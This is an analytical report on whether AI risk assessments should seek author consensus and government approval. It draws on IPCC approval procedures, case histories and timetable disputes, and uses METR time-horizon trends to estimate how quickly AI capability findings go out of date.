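# Author Consensus and Unanimous Government Approval in AI Risk Assessment

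## What consensus and government approval mean, and how fast AI findings age

A scientific assessment is a report that evaluates and summarises existing research for decision-makers, without conducting new experiments. The best-known assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose members are governments and whose reports are written by large teams of scientists. Under its principles (IPCC, 2013), its role is to assess the science of human-induced climate change while staying neutral on policy.

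AI now has assessments of the same kind. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), with contributions from over 100 experts, brings together the evidence on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to make them safer. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN AI Panel, published its first report in July 2026. The UN General Assembly had appointed the panel's 40 experts that February.

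Anyone setting up an AI risk assessment has to decide whether its authors must agree with one another and whether governments must approve the text. People often confuse these two questions. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* separates the process in which scientists assess the knowledge and reach consensus on it from the one in which decision-makers consider the result and decide whether to accept it as authoritative. Either can happen without the other. For example, the members of the UN AI Panel agreed on a report that no government approved, and governments could in principle approve a text that describes disagreement among its authors.

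### Agreement among authors, agreement among governments

Author consensus means that no author maintains an objection to the text, even if some disagree with parts of it. The UN AI Panel describes its report as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that it expects no member to endorse every single point. For example, a labour economist may think the paragraph on cybersecurity is overstated and still accept it.

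Authors who disagree about a risk can also reach consensus on a text, for example by all agreeing to the sentence "experts disagree about this risk". Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), lead authors should identify disparate views that have significant scientific or technical support, and the arguments for them. Slides by Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, put online by ENSSER (2025), a European network of scientists, include a stricter requirement that authors record scientifically valid views they cannot reconcile with the consensus.

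Government consensus is a decision that governments take without a vote because none of them sustains an objection. It differs from a unanimous vote, although the two often get the same name. If a vote requires every government to say yes, a delegation that abstains or has no instructions from its capital can block the proposal. Under consensus, the chair asks whether anyone objects, and silence counts as assent. Most delegations may say nothing. An objector has to speak up, give reasons and persist, and many objections disappear once somebody offers different wording. Consensus therefore requires unanimity only among the delegations that speak up, but a single delegation that cares enough can still hold up the decision.

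The IPCC's written rule does not give a lone objecting delegation a veto. It commits members to "use all best endeavours to reach consensus" on a report. If they judge consensus impossible, the differing views are to be explained and, on request, recorded. The rule therefore allows a meeting to note a lone objection and move on, though whether it does so depends more on politics than on law.

Line-by-line approval is the most demanding form of government consensus in use. Governments meet, with authors present, and agree on each sentence of a summary before it is published. The IPCC reserves the word "approval" for text that has gone through "detailed, line by line discussion and agreement". It uses this procedure for the summary for policymakers, the short opening document, which is the part of the assessment most readers will see. The chapters it summarizes need only "acceptance", which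 involves no discussion of individual lines.

### Credibility, legitimacy and time

The usual argument for involving governments comes from research on how scientific advice gets used. *Volcano alert level systems* recounts that Cash and colleagues drew on more than 30 case studies and identified three linked criteria: the information has to be scientifically credible, relevant to the people who need it, and legitimate, both in itself and in how it was produced. *From regional climate models to usable information* stresses that advice needs enough of all three at once. Extra rigour does not make up for a lack of legitimacy if many of the intended readers regard the report as someone else's propaganda.

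Credibility here means meeting the standards that scientists apply to evidence and method. Political legitimacy means that governments are willing to treat the findings as a common basis for decisions, and they will probably be more willing if they think the process was fair and had some part in it. Relevance includes timeliness, which is the part most likely to fail for AI. An official deciding in December about the models then on sale gets limited help from even an excellent account of the previous winter's models.

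It is hard to make a report credible, timely and acceptable to governments all at once, because the usual ways of achieving one make another harder. Outside review makes a text more credible but takes time. The IPCC normally allows at least six weeks for expert review and at least eight for a second round with governments, a total of at least fourteen weeks, not counting drafting and redrafting. Requiring government approval can make governments readier to stand behind the text, but it needs a long meeting and gives officials a say over wording that scientists would otherwise settle themselves, which may lower the report's standing among scientists.

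Rushing an assessment to include last month's results has risks too, because it means relying on the evidence that outsiders have had the least chance to check. Much of the newest evidence about AI comes from the companies that build it. According to the UN AI Panel, those companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own systems, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Waiting for better evidence is also risky. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to make a decision but may get it too late.

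### The calls of 2023 for an "IPCC for AI"

The most prominent push to copy the climate panel came in October 2023, shortly before the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, argued that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of what AI is and how fast it is developing. They proposed an International Panel on AI Safety that would regularly evaluate the state of AI, its risks and the likely timing of what comes next. The panel would not do fundamental research or make policy proposals.

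Eight days later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) set out design principles for the panel in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. They wanted experts from around the world, independent funding, respect for companies' intellectual property and a "state-of-the-art, actionable scientific consensus". Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which published the proposal, and the seven signatories also included Schmidt and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic.

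Both texts borrowed the IPCC's synthesis of research but left out the role of governments. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted researchers in charge "rather than political appointees or diplomats" and said that the IPCC worked the same way. This is at best half true, since the IPCC is an intergovernmental body and diplomats are in the room when it approves a summary. Suleyman and colleagues listed "minimizing entanglement with politics" among their principles and left "achieving broad international buy-in" for further discussion. The proposal called for both author consensus and the trust of governments, but did not explain how to earn that trust without giving governments a say in the text.

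No panel of that name followed. The countries at Bletchley instead mandated the series of reports that Bengio leads.

### A yardstick for "fast-moving"

Test scores are one way to measure how fast AI is advancing, which helps in judging an assessment procedure. The UN AI Panel reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. But scores can't exceed 100%, so once every leading model scores near the top, the test is no longer useful for distinguishing very capable models from better ones.

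METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures them by time horizon, a scale with no built-in ceiling. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of software tasks and, for most tasks, uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent on each task several times and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from task length. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon has roughly even odds of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours, though the agent usually works several times faster.

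The UN AI Panel cites one study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. The Panel's chart of METR's data shows a doubling time of 6.6 months, and of 4.6 months since October 2024.

From a doubling time it is easy to work out how far a finding has fallen behind. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, then a delay of *t* months contains *t/d* doublings, and the quantity has grown by a factor of

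2^(*t/d*)

With a two-month delay and a four-month doubling time, the factor is 2^0.5, or about 1.4. The factors for the two ends of the panel's range are as follows.

| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 8 |
| 2 years | 11 | 64 |
| 6½ years | about 2,260 | about 741,000 |

The last row covers six and a half years because that is close to the length of an IPCC assessment cycle. Its right-hand figure is not a forecast, but the slower rate is more plausible than it looks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes. Dividing that by 2,260, the slower rate's growth factor over the period, gives about six seconds for early 2019. The leading language model then was GPT-2, which could do little that a person would call a task.

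The delay that matters runs from the evidence cut-off, the last date for including new research, to the day somebody uses the report. If an annual report has a cut-off two months before publication, its evidence is 14 months old just before its successor appears, and the factor is between 4 and 11. To keep a capability finding within a factor of two, the whole delay has to stay under four to seven months. The IPCC's fourteen weeks of review would take up between about half and four fifths of that time.

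Actual progress comes in jumps, so findings can age faster than the smooth curve suggests. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin points to OpenAI's o3 model, which made striking advances in abstract reasoning and appeared after the text of the first International AI Safety Report was finalised in December 2024 but before the report was published in January 2025. Forecasters have the same problem. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would grow from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. A model that Anthropic released two and a half months after the previous record-holder then measured about 12 hours. That was an increase by a factor of about 2.4, compared with the 1.3 to 1.5 that the formula gives for that interval. The measurement was very uncertain (the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours),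 and Cotra did not take the exact figure literally.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The trend may not continue, and estimates of its past rate depend on the starting year. METR finds a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At 89 days, a year's delay means growth by a factor of about 17, well outside the range in the table. Growth could equally slow down.

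Few tasks are long enough to test the limits of the newest models, and METR warned in May 2026 that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update with new evidence, said in their title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This matters less for the calculation of ageing, because the formula uses only the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

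A task that is eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

These are also mostly tidy software tasks that a computer can mark, and progress elsewhere looks slower. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of the METR trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI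 found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Naam mainly criticizes the extrapolations, not METR's measurements. But if the gap holds up, statements about what AI does in real workplaces stay accurate for longer than the table implies.

Many findings in an assessment can be overturned suddenly but don't steadily go out of date. The UN AI Panel explains that language models learn to predict patterns in text, so fluent text is easier for them to produce than factual text. That should hold for as long as developers train models in this way. The panel also observes that developers largely design their own safety evaluations, which will stay true until a law or a budget changes it. It notes that studies of AI's effects come mostly from rich, English-speaking settings,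 a gap that researchers will need years to fill. By contrast, the same report gives the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, as 88%, up from 19% in January 2025. After a year of review and negotiation, the finding about English-speaking settings would probably still be accurate, but the FrontierMath score would be out of date.

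## The IPCC: how authors and governments agree a text

The IPCC has completed six assessments since 1990. For each one, its 195 member governments commission a report and agree on its outline, scientists write it over several years, and the governments then approve the summary.

For each assessment, three working groups report on the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and mitigation (ways to limit it). A synthesis report then draws the three reports together. An assessment typically takes five to seven years, according to *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports from inside UN environmental talks. The sixth assessment took about eight years.

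### From the outline to the final draft

Under the procedures of the IPCC (2011), a report begins with a scoping meeting, where invited experts draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to go ahead with the report and settle its scope, schedule and budget. Some governments use this stage to keep topics out of the report. *The Politics of Approval*, a book chapter based on interviews and observation of IPCC meetings, describes how large emitters in the fifth assessment resisted outline headings that would have allowed analysis of how countries are classified. The same dispute came back at the end of the process, in 2014.

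Governments and participating organisations nominate authors. Each working group's bureau, a small team of experts elected by governments, picks from those nominees and can add others. The sixth assessment had 782 authors, who dealt with 66,000 peer-reviewed articles and almost 200,000 review comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas*.

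Three rounds of review follow, with redrafting in between. Experts review the draft first, then experts and governments review it together, and finally governments send written comments on the summary for policymakers. The first round takes at least six weeks and the other two at least eight weeks each. That is 22 weeks of reading time, or about five months, and the AI capabilities that METR measures would roughly double in that time. Real schedules are much longer. In the fifth assessment, experts reviewed the first draft on physical science from December 2011 to February 2012, and governments approved the summary in September 2013.

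The evidence cut-off falls some months before approval. The main dates of the sixth assessment were as follows.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Governments elect the experts who lead the cycle | October 2015 |
| Governments approve the outlines of the three working group reports | September 2017 |
| Evidence cut-off for the physical science report | January 2021 |
| Governments approve the physical science summary | August 2021 |
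| Governments approve the impacts summary | February 2022 |
| Governments approve the mitigation summary | April 2022 |
| Governments approve the synthesis summary | March 2023 |

The physical science report was about six months behind the literature when governments approved its summary. The synthesis drew only on reports that had already been through the process, so its physical science was about 26 months old by March 2023. An estimate of global warming is still good after two years, but the length of the software tasks that AI can complete would have grown more than tenfold in that time.

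Researchers also publish on climate faster than author teams can read, and the share of available studies that each IPCC assessment cites has fallen.

### Acceptance, adoption and approval

Governments approve only the summaries for policymakers line by line. They accept the chapters, which run to thousands of pages, as comprehensive, objective and balanced. The authors remain responsible for the content, and the cover must carry a notice that governments have not approved the report in detail.

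"Adoption" is a level of endorsement between approval and acceptance, in which governments endorse a text section by section, roughly a page at a time. It applies to the longer part of the synthesis report and to the overview chapters of the IPCC's manuals for counting emissions. An approved summary has to be consistent with the chapters, but authors may also change a chapter after the session to match the summary, provided they list the changes in writing.

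Governments also review the IPCC's technical papers, but do not approve, accept or adopt them. A technical paper goes through two rounds of comment of at least four weeks each, and the authors then finalise it with the IPCC's bureau, which acts as an editorial board. If the text does not otherwise reflect a government's objection, the bureau can have it put in a footnote. This would be an attractive model for AI, except that a technical paper may only use material from existing IPCC reports.

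### How authors express confidence and doubt

An IPCC guidance note defines the fixed vocabulary that authors must use to describe uncertainty. For each finding, they rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement in the literature as low, medium or high. The two ratings together give a level of confidence, from very low to very high. High confidence therefore reflects the state of the research, not a vote among the authors.

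Where authors can put a probability on a finding, they use a second set of terms.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Governments argue over the IPCC's likelihood terms because each one stands for a range of probabilities. In 2007 the draft stated that human greenhouse gas emissions had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming. China and Saudi Arabia proposed weakening the phrase. One option was to drop "very", which would have lowered the stated probability from at least 90% to at least 66%, but the final text kept the word.

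If significant scientific differences remain after the reviews, the review editors, who oversee how authors respond to comments, must ensure that an annex describes those differences. Some critics think that scientists looking for common ground already understate risk before any diplomat sees the text.

### What happens in an approval session

In-person sessions are supposed to last about five days. During the pandemic, the IPCC held them online over two weeks. Delegations sit in alphabetical order with the summary on a screen in front of them, and one of the working group's co-chairs usually presides. The authors responsible for each passage explain it from the podium. Delegates ask for clarification or propose new wording, and the authors tell them whether the proposal fits the underlying chapter.

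If the plenary cannot agree on a passage, the chair sends it to a contact group, which is a scheduled side meeting, or to a "huddle", which may take place in a corridor. The resulting wording must go back to the full session. A delegation that missed the side meeting can reopen the matter there, sometimes for good reason, since several groups often meet at once and many countries send only one person.

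The authors "hold the pen", as Earth Negotiations Bulletin puts it. In March 2023 they rejected an Iranian request to mention natural causes of warming, whose contribution they considered minimal, and a German attempt to soften a sentence about the trade-offs of new technology. When Ecuador questioned a "high confidence" label and India asked to delete the sentence, the chair, Hoesung Lee, reminded them that such qualifiers were the authors' responsibility. *IPCC 58th Session*, by QUNO, a Quaker organisation that attended as an observer, says the authors have the right to refuse any suggestion that challenges the integrity of the science.

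That right protects well against false sentences, but much less well against the removal of true ones. A delegation that cannot get a sentence changed can keep objecting until time runs short, and authors can't argue that deleting it contradicts the chapter. Objections can sometimes change the qualifiers too. In 2007 a lead author of the impacts report reportedly walked out after objections from China and Saudi Arabia had lowered the stated certainty of a finding, though accounts of the incident differ.

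### The rule for when consensus fails

The tenth principle governing the IPCC applies when the governments in a meeting judge consensus impossible. Procedural questions are then "decided according to the General Regulations of the WMO". The WMO (World Meteorological Organization) is one of the IPCC's two parent bodies, and its regulations provide for votes. If the disagreement is over a report, the differing views are recorded. Views on science go into the scientific document itself, where appropriate, and views on policy or procedure go into the minutes of the session.

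So governments can vote on how to run a meeting, but the principle does not provide for a vote on what a report contains. The governments present must judge that consensus is out of reach before they can record a disagreement and move on, and the principle does not specify how they make that judgement. If the objectors insist that agreement is still possible, the meeting may continue.

The provision for recording differing views dates from 1991, and governments have amended the principles several times since, including in October 2013. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026) records that a review of the principles that month ended without an amendment. Saudi Arabia had asked for consensus on all decisions, including procedural ones, and India wanted no decision without consensus. The Netherlands objected that this would hamper decision-making. The question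 had practical importance because governments were then deadlocked over the timetable for the next assessment.

The rule has worked mainly as a threat. At the 1995 session on physical science in Madrid, the Saudi delegation objected to text from a contact group it had not attended. When the lead author Ben Santer protested, the head of the delegation, Mohammad Al-Sabban, replied that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". Saudi Arabia was eventually the only country still objecting, and it withdrew its objection to avoid being named alone in a footnote.

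Governments also used a version of the rule in 2023. The United States and several other countries wanted to remove a figure on investment needs from the longer synthesis report, while China, Mexico and others wanted to keep it. The chair asked delegates to stop debating its merits, the page passed with the figure in it, and the US had its opposition recorded. However, governments work through the longer report section by section, and everyone was exhausted. A footnote probably embarrasses one isolated government more than it would a group of large ones.

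### How approval changes a summary

The best measurements come from *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016). For all eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments (2007 to 2014), it compares the draft that governments received for written comment with the version they approved.

Every summary got longer during approval, by between 17% and 53%, excluding words in figures and tables. In the fifth assessment, the average rose from 8,309 words to 10,518. The trend has continued. *The Politics of Approval* reports that the 2022 mitigation summary grew from 31 pages to 53, and suggests that some governments may have wanted a document that was harder to use.

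The team also divided the number of words deleted from each summary by the number added. For six of the eight, the ratio was between 0.07 and 0.17. It was 0.33 for the 2014 mitigation summary and 0.47 for the 2007 impacts summary, and published accounts describe both approval sessions as unusually tense.

Politically sensitive passages usually grew as well. A passage on the apparent slowdown in warming, which had drawn press attention before the session, grew from 54 words to 128, and one on cumulative emissions grew from 145 to 275. But the section on international cooperation in the 2014 mitigation summary shrank from 677 words to 233, and the synthesis report lost a box on the central goal of the UN climate treaty. Governments had approved a similar box at the impacts session earlier that year, where it grew by a third, so the topic alone does not explain the loss. Mach and colleagues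 think the way the chairs manage a session also matters.

Researchers assigned up to two purposes to each of the 886 revisions to the IPCC's 2014 impacts summary. Authors had made 598 of the revisions before the approval session, largely in response to written comments, and the other 288 came from the session. The earlier changes were mostly about clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. Policy relevance rose from 6% of the purposes before the session to 15% during it, while scientific rigour fell from 18% to 10%.

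About two thirds of the revisions thus came from a written consultation, which requires no unanimity. An AI assessment could have that part of the benefit without an approval session, though perhaps not all of it, since authors may read a government's comments more carefully when they know it can hold up the text a few weeks later.

These results have two weaknesses. Chris Field, one of the four researchers, had co-chaired the working group whose revisions they classified, and in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* he calls the approval process "a little jewel". The word counts don't depend on anyone's opinion of the process, but the sorting of revisions by purpose does. The comparison also begins with a draft whose authors knew that governments would go through it line by line, so the data don't show anything they left out to avoid a dispute.

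### The mitigation summary of 2014

In April 2014 governments met to approve the summary of the fifth assessment's report on mitigation. The draft contained figures that grouped greenhouse gas emissions by region and by countries' income. These were highly contentious because governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement of 2015. Under the Kyoto Protocol, only developed countries had targets for cutting emissions. Grouping countries by income would have put the developing countries with fast-growing emissions in a separate category, and might have suggested that they too should take on commitments.

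The disagreement was already clear from the written comments on the final draft. China complained that the summary focused on recent emissions, especially those from 2000 to 2010, and neglected cumulative and per-person emissions. Other comments were in line with developed countries' positions. One called the split between developed and developing countries uninformative and asked for data on the major economies. Another disputed that developed countries bore most of the responsibility, since developing countries accounted for 48% of cumulative emissions from 1850 to 2010.

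At the session, a contact group worked on the problem for three days but failed to resolve it. Governments then removed the figures, all the related paragraphs, and the references to the chapters that contained the material. *The Politics of Approval* reports four deleted figures, while Mach and colleagues count three figures and ten panels. The countries that opposed using income groups said openly that they feared policymakers would use the summary in the treaty negotiations.

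People who had worked on the report disagreed about what had gone wrong. Robert Stavins, who had drafted the section on international cooperation, said delegates in small closed meetings had worked to suppress text that could weaken their negotiating positions. He complained in a letter to the IPCC's bureau, and later posted the letter and the deleted section on his blog. Other authors published the missing figures in the journal *Science*.

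Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who had also worked on the report, called country grouping perhaps the most contentious issue. They still argued that scientists and governments should keep producing summaries together, and that authors should think harder in advance about how a government will read a chart. Mach and colleagues similarly think the authors may have soured the mood by rewriting so much just before the session that delegates could not digest it.

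Stavins disagrees with Dubash and colleagues about the remedy, but their accounts of what happened are compatible. Governments removed accurate material for political reasons, and the choice of categories had political consequences whether or not the authors intended any. The loss was smaller than it first appears, because the chapters kept the analysis and anyone could look up the figures in *Science*. But few policymakers read the chapters, and the deleted material lacked the governments' approval.

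Governments sometimes approve text even after strong opposition. Seven months earlier, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil had opposed text on the "carbon budget", the total carbon dioxide that humanity can emit for a given level of warming. *Changing climate change* recounts that the authors had heard rumours of resistance and prepared for it, down to the support for each sentence in the chapter. Governments approved the carbon budget text, reportedly as the last part of the summary.

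### The synthesis session of March 2023

Over 650 people from 135 countries registered for the session in Interlaken, Switzerland, that closed the sixth assessment. The authors had taken much of the draft, often word for word, from published reports, including summaries that governments had already approved. The participants still needed a week of meetings, worked around the clock at the end, and finished 49 hours late.

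Some of the debate was over minor details. Delegates discussed whether the summary needed both "1.1°C" and "1.09°C" for the same warming, and deleted the rounded figure from the paragraph. Other changes were more substantive. India, China, Brazil, Iran and Saudi Arabia wanted to strike "carbon dioxide and methane" from a sentence about the gases that cause warming. A huddle moved the information to a footnote, with the contribution of each gas. By the weekend, both authors and delegates were tired. When asked why "countries" had become "regions" in one sentence, the authors could not remember and changed it back.

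Many delegates from developing countries could not change their flights. After Brazil's delegate left on Sunday, no South American or African country was represented in the room. Those still there agreed informally to make only essential further changes. India's delegate warned against "sacrificing inclusivity in the pursuit of accuracy". Many of the countries most exposed to climate change were absent by the end, although the main justification for the procedure is that every government takes part.

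Press reports focused on interference. The Japan Times reported that China, the US and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that had significantly altered the summary. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC* reports that Finland tried to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change but failed after Saudi Arabia objected. Here one government blocked another's addition, which is less serious than removing what the authors wrote. Both articles relied on reporting by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which concluded that no single delegation had dominated.

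### The costs of approval

Dilution is well documented in some cases, most clearly in 2014. The evidence that summaries are generally diluted is weaker, because most gain far more words than they lose and there is no agreed way to measure whether the longer text is vaguer. Repeated insertions can blur a message, however. At the 2022 mitigation session, Saudi Arabia intervened at least seven times to add "unabated" to statements about reducing emissions, which narrows them to emissions that are not captured. *Governmental Approval* argues that government involvement, which is meant to make reports more relevant to policy, sometimes makes them irrelevant to it.

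Approval takes up only a small part of an IPCC cycle. The four approval sessions of the sixth assessment lasted 48 days in total, in a process of more than seven years. The final round of written comments adds at least eight weeks to each report, and authors then have roughly two weeks to redraft. An AI assessment that copied only the final comments, the redrafting and a session of one or two weeks would come out 11 or 12 weeks later, assuming governments agreed on time. At the doubling times that the UN AI Panel cites, capabilities would grow by about 30% to 60% in that time. That is a substantial delay for an annual report, but much of the IPCC's slowness comes from its scale and would not carry over.

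Participation looks lopsided. In the synthesis report sessions for which *The Politics of Approval* has records, 177 countries attended at least once, and 59% of them were represented by a single delegate. About 30 governments do most of the talking. In the three working group sessions of the sixth assessment, the EU and its members made 24% of the recorded interventions, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the US 9%. A small delegation can't cover parallel contact groups or sit through the night in shifts. Governments that haven't conducted a national review of the draft also arrive with less to say. In one IPCC survey, six of 19 respondents from developing countries and economies in transition reported conducting no such review for the third or fourth assessments.

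But the size of a delegation is a poor guide to influence. Japan's delegations have averaged 15 people and India's 2.8, yet India spoke much more. Experience seems to count for more, especially knowing the rules and remembering which wording resolved an earlier dispute. Approval can also correct an imbalance among the scientists. In the last two assessments, 60% of the authors who drafted summaries came from 14 countries, and over a third came from the US, Germany and the UK. For many developing countries, the approval session is the best opportunity to challenge how those authors frame the problem. Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago together made 6% of the interventions in the sixth assessment's working group sessions, often in support of the authors.

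### Whether governments own what they approve

The main argument for accepting these drawbacks is that approval turns the scientists' report into the governments' own. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that because all governments had approved the fourth assessment, they had "full ownership of its contents". A government that has accepted a sentence at one meeting will find it awkward to dispute it at the next, particularly if the same officials attend both, as many do.

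The treaty talks offer some support for this. In *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) observe that negotiators there usually do not question the approved view of climate change. Buck and colleagues see producing a shared, politically legitimate account as a core function of the IPCC, separate from reviewing the literature. The fierce arguments in the approval sessions are indirect evidence for the same point, because governments would be unlikely to keep arguing until Sunday evening over a text that bound nobody.

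Still, most of this is the judgement of people who have taken part in the process or studied it closely, and some cases fit it poorly. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming. Despite this approval, the US, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report at the annual climate conference two months later, though they did not reject its findings outright.

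Findings can also enter negotiations without line-by-line approval. A table in the 2007 mitigation report, later known as the "Bali Box", set out how developed and developing countries might share the work of cutting emissions. It came from a chapter that governments had accepted but not approved line by line. The table shaped negotiators' discussions at the climate conference in Bali that year, although they eventually rejected the approach.

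A delegation's ownership of a text may not spread to the rest of its state either. David Warrilow, Britain's chief delegate for two decades, was among the most respected people in the approval sessions, yet *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas* found that members of the British parliament underestimate how urgently global emissions need to peak.

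The ownership argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of the IPCC's authority comes from government approval and how much from the size and care of the underlying scientific work. Comparing IPCC assessments can't separate the two effects, because governments have approved the summaries in every assessment since the first.

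## When governments did not agree: the IPCC timetable and the Global Environment Outlook

Governments have approved every summary that the IPCC has taken to an approval session, though sometimes late and sometimes with a few figures missing. But since January 2024, the IPCC's members have been unable to agree on when to publish the main reports of the seventh assessment. And in October 2025, governments failed to approve the summary of the Global Environment Outlook, a broader assessment run by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), at a meeting in Nairobi.

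### Six sessions without a timetable

The IPCC's seventh assessment began in July 2023. In Istanbul in January 2024, governments agreed to publish the synthesis report in 2029, according to *Q&A*, an explainer by Keating (2026) for the news site Carbon Brief. They could not agree on dates for the three working group reports that have to come first.

Governments settled the work plans of the previous two assessments "with little difficulty", according to an Earth Negotiations Bulletin report quoted in Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025). This time the timing mattered because of the global stocktake, a review of collective progress that countries carry out every five years under the Paris Agreement. The second stocktake ends in late 2028 at the climate summit COP33, and its findings are meant to inform the next round of national targets.

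In Sofia in the summer of 2024, the scientists who co-chair the IPCC working groups proposed finishing all three reports between May and August 2028. Governments put off the decision. In *Inside the IPCC 61st Plenary Meeting*, an observer from the Union of Concerned Scientists reported a hope that governments would agree once delegates knew more about the reports' contents.

In February 2025, governments meeting in Hangzhou approved the outlines of all three reports, so the search for authors could start, but they still set no dates. The session ended more than 30 hours late, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). The United States was also pulling back. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* cites press reports that the ten staff supporting the mitigation group had to stop all IPCC work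 that month. The US had provided about 30% of the voluntary contributions to the IPCC's budgets since 1988.

At Lima in October 2025 the co-chairs tried to meet the objections by moving approval of the impacts report from June to July 2028 and of the mitigation report from July to September, and by lengthening the review periods. Grenada called the result a "compromise of a compromise". Some delegations then asked for a chart of the dates. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, presented one, which led to a new round of objections because it showed reviews overlapping with each other and with UN climate meetings.

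Before the March 2026 session in Bangkok, Jim Skea saw so little flexibility that he left the timetable off the provisional agenda. Some small delegations therefore stayed home, and others came without instructions on the subject. Saudi Arabia and India insisted on discussing it anyway. According to *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton and Wilkins, 2026), one draft decision would have set up a task group to work on the timetable before the next session, but 11 countries, most of them European or Latin American, said they could not support it. Skea removed the task group from the draft, and 18 other countries, including India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya, opposed the new version. After a last huddle, Skea closed the item without a decision.

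Governments at the same session could not agree to approve the official reports of the previous three sessions. Germany and France wanted the reports to show which countries had said what. India replied that it does not matter how many countries spoke for or against a position, because the IPCC works by consensus.

### Four options at Addis Ababa

The next session, held in Addis Ababa from 12 to 16 October 2026, was governments' last chance to choose a timetable that fitted the stocktake. A contact group produced seven options and cut them to four. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four. The last column compares them with the stocktake's end in late 2028.

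| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation | Reports ready for COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

Option 1 is the co-chairs' revised proposal from Lima, and Option 3 follows submissions by Saudi Arabia and India. The options hardly differ on the physical science report, but their earliest and latest dates for the mitigation report are ten months apart. By then, governments had argued about the timetable for almost three years.

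The stocktake's technical phase, in which experts review the evidence, ends in June 2028. None of the four options would deliver more than the physical science report by then. Antigua and Barbuda had suggested approving all three reports between February and April 2028, but the contact group dropped that idea. Even the faster options would therefore deliver the other two reports only in time for the stocktake's final, political phase, which somewhat weakens the case for hurrying.

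On the Friday evening Skea suspended the session. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting quotes his description of it as a "profound disappointment".

### The two camps

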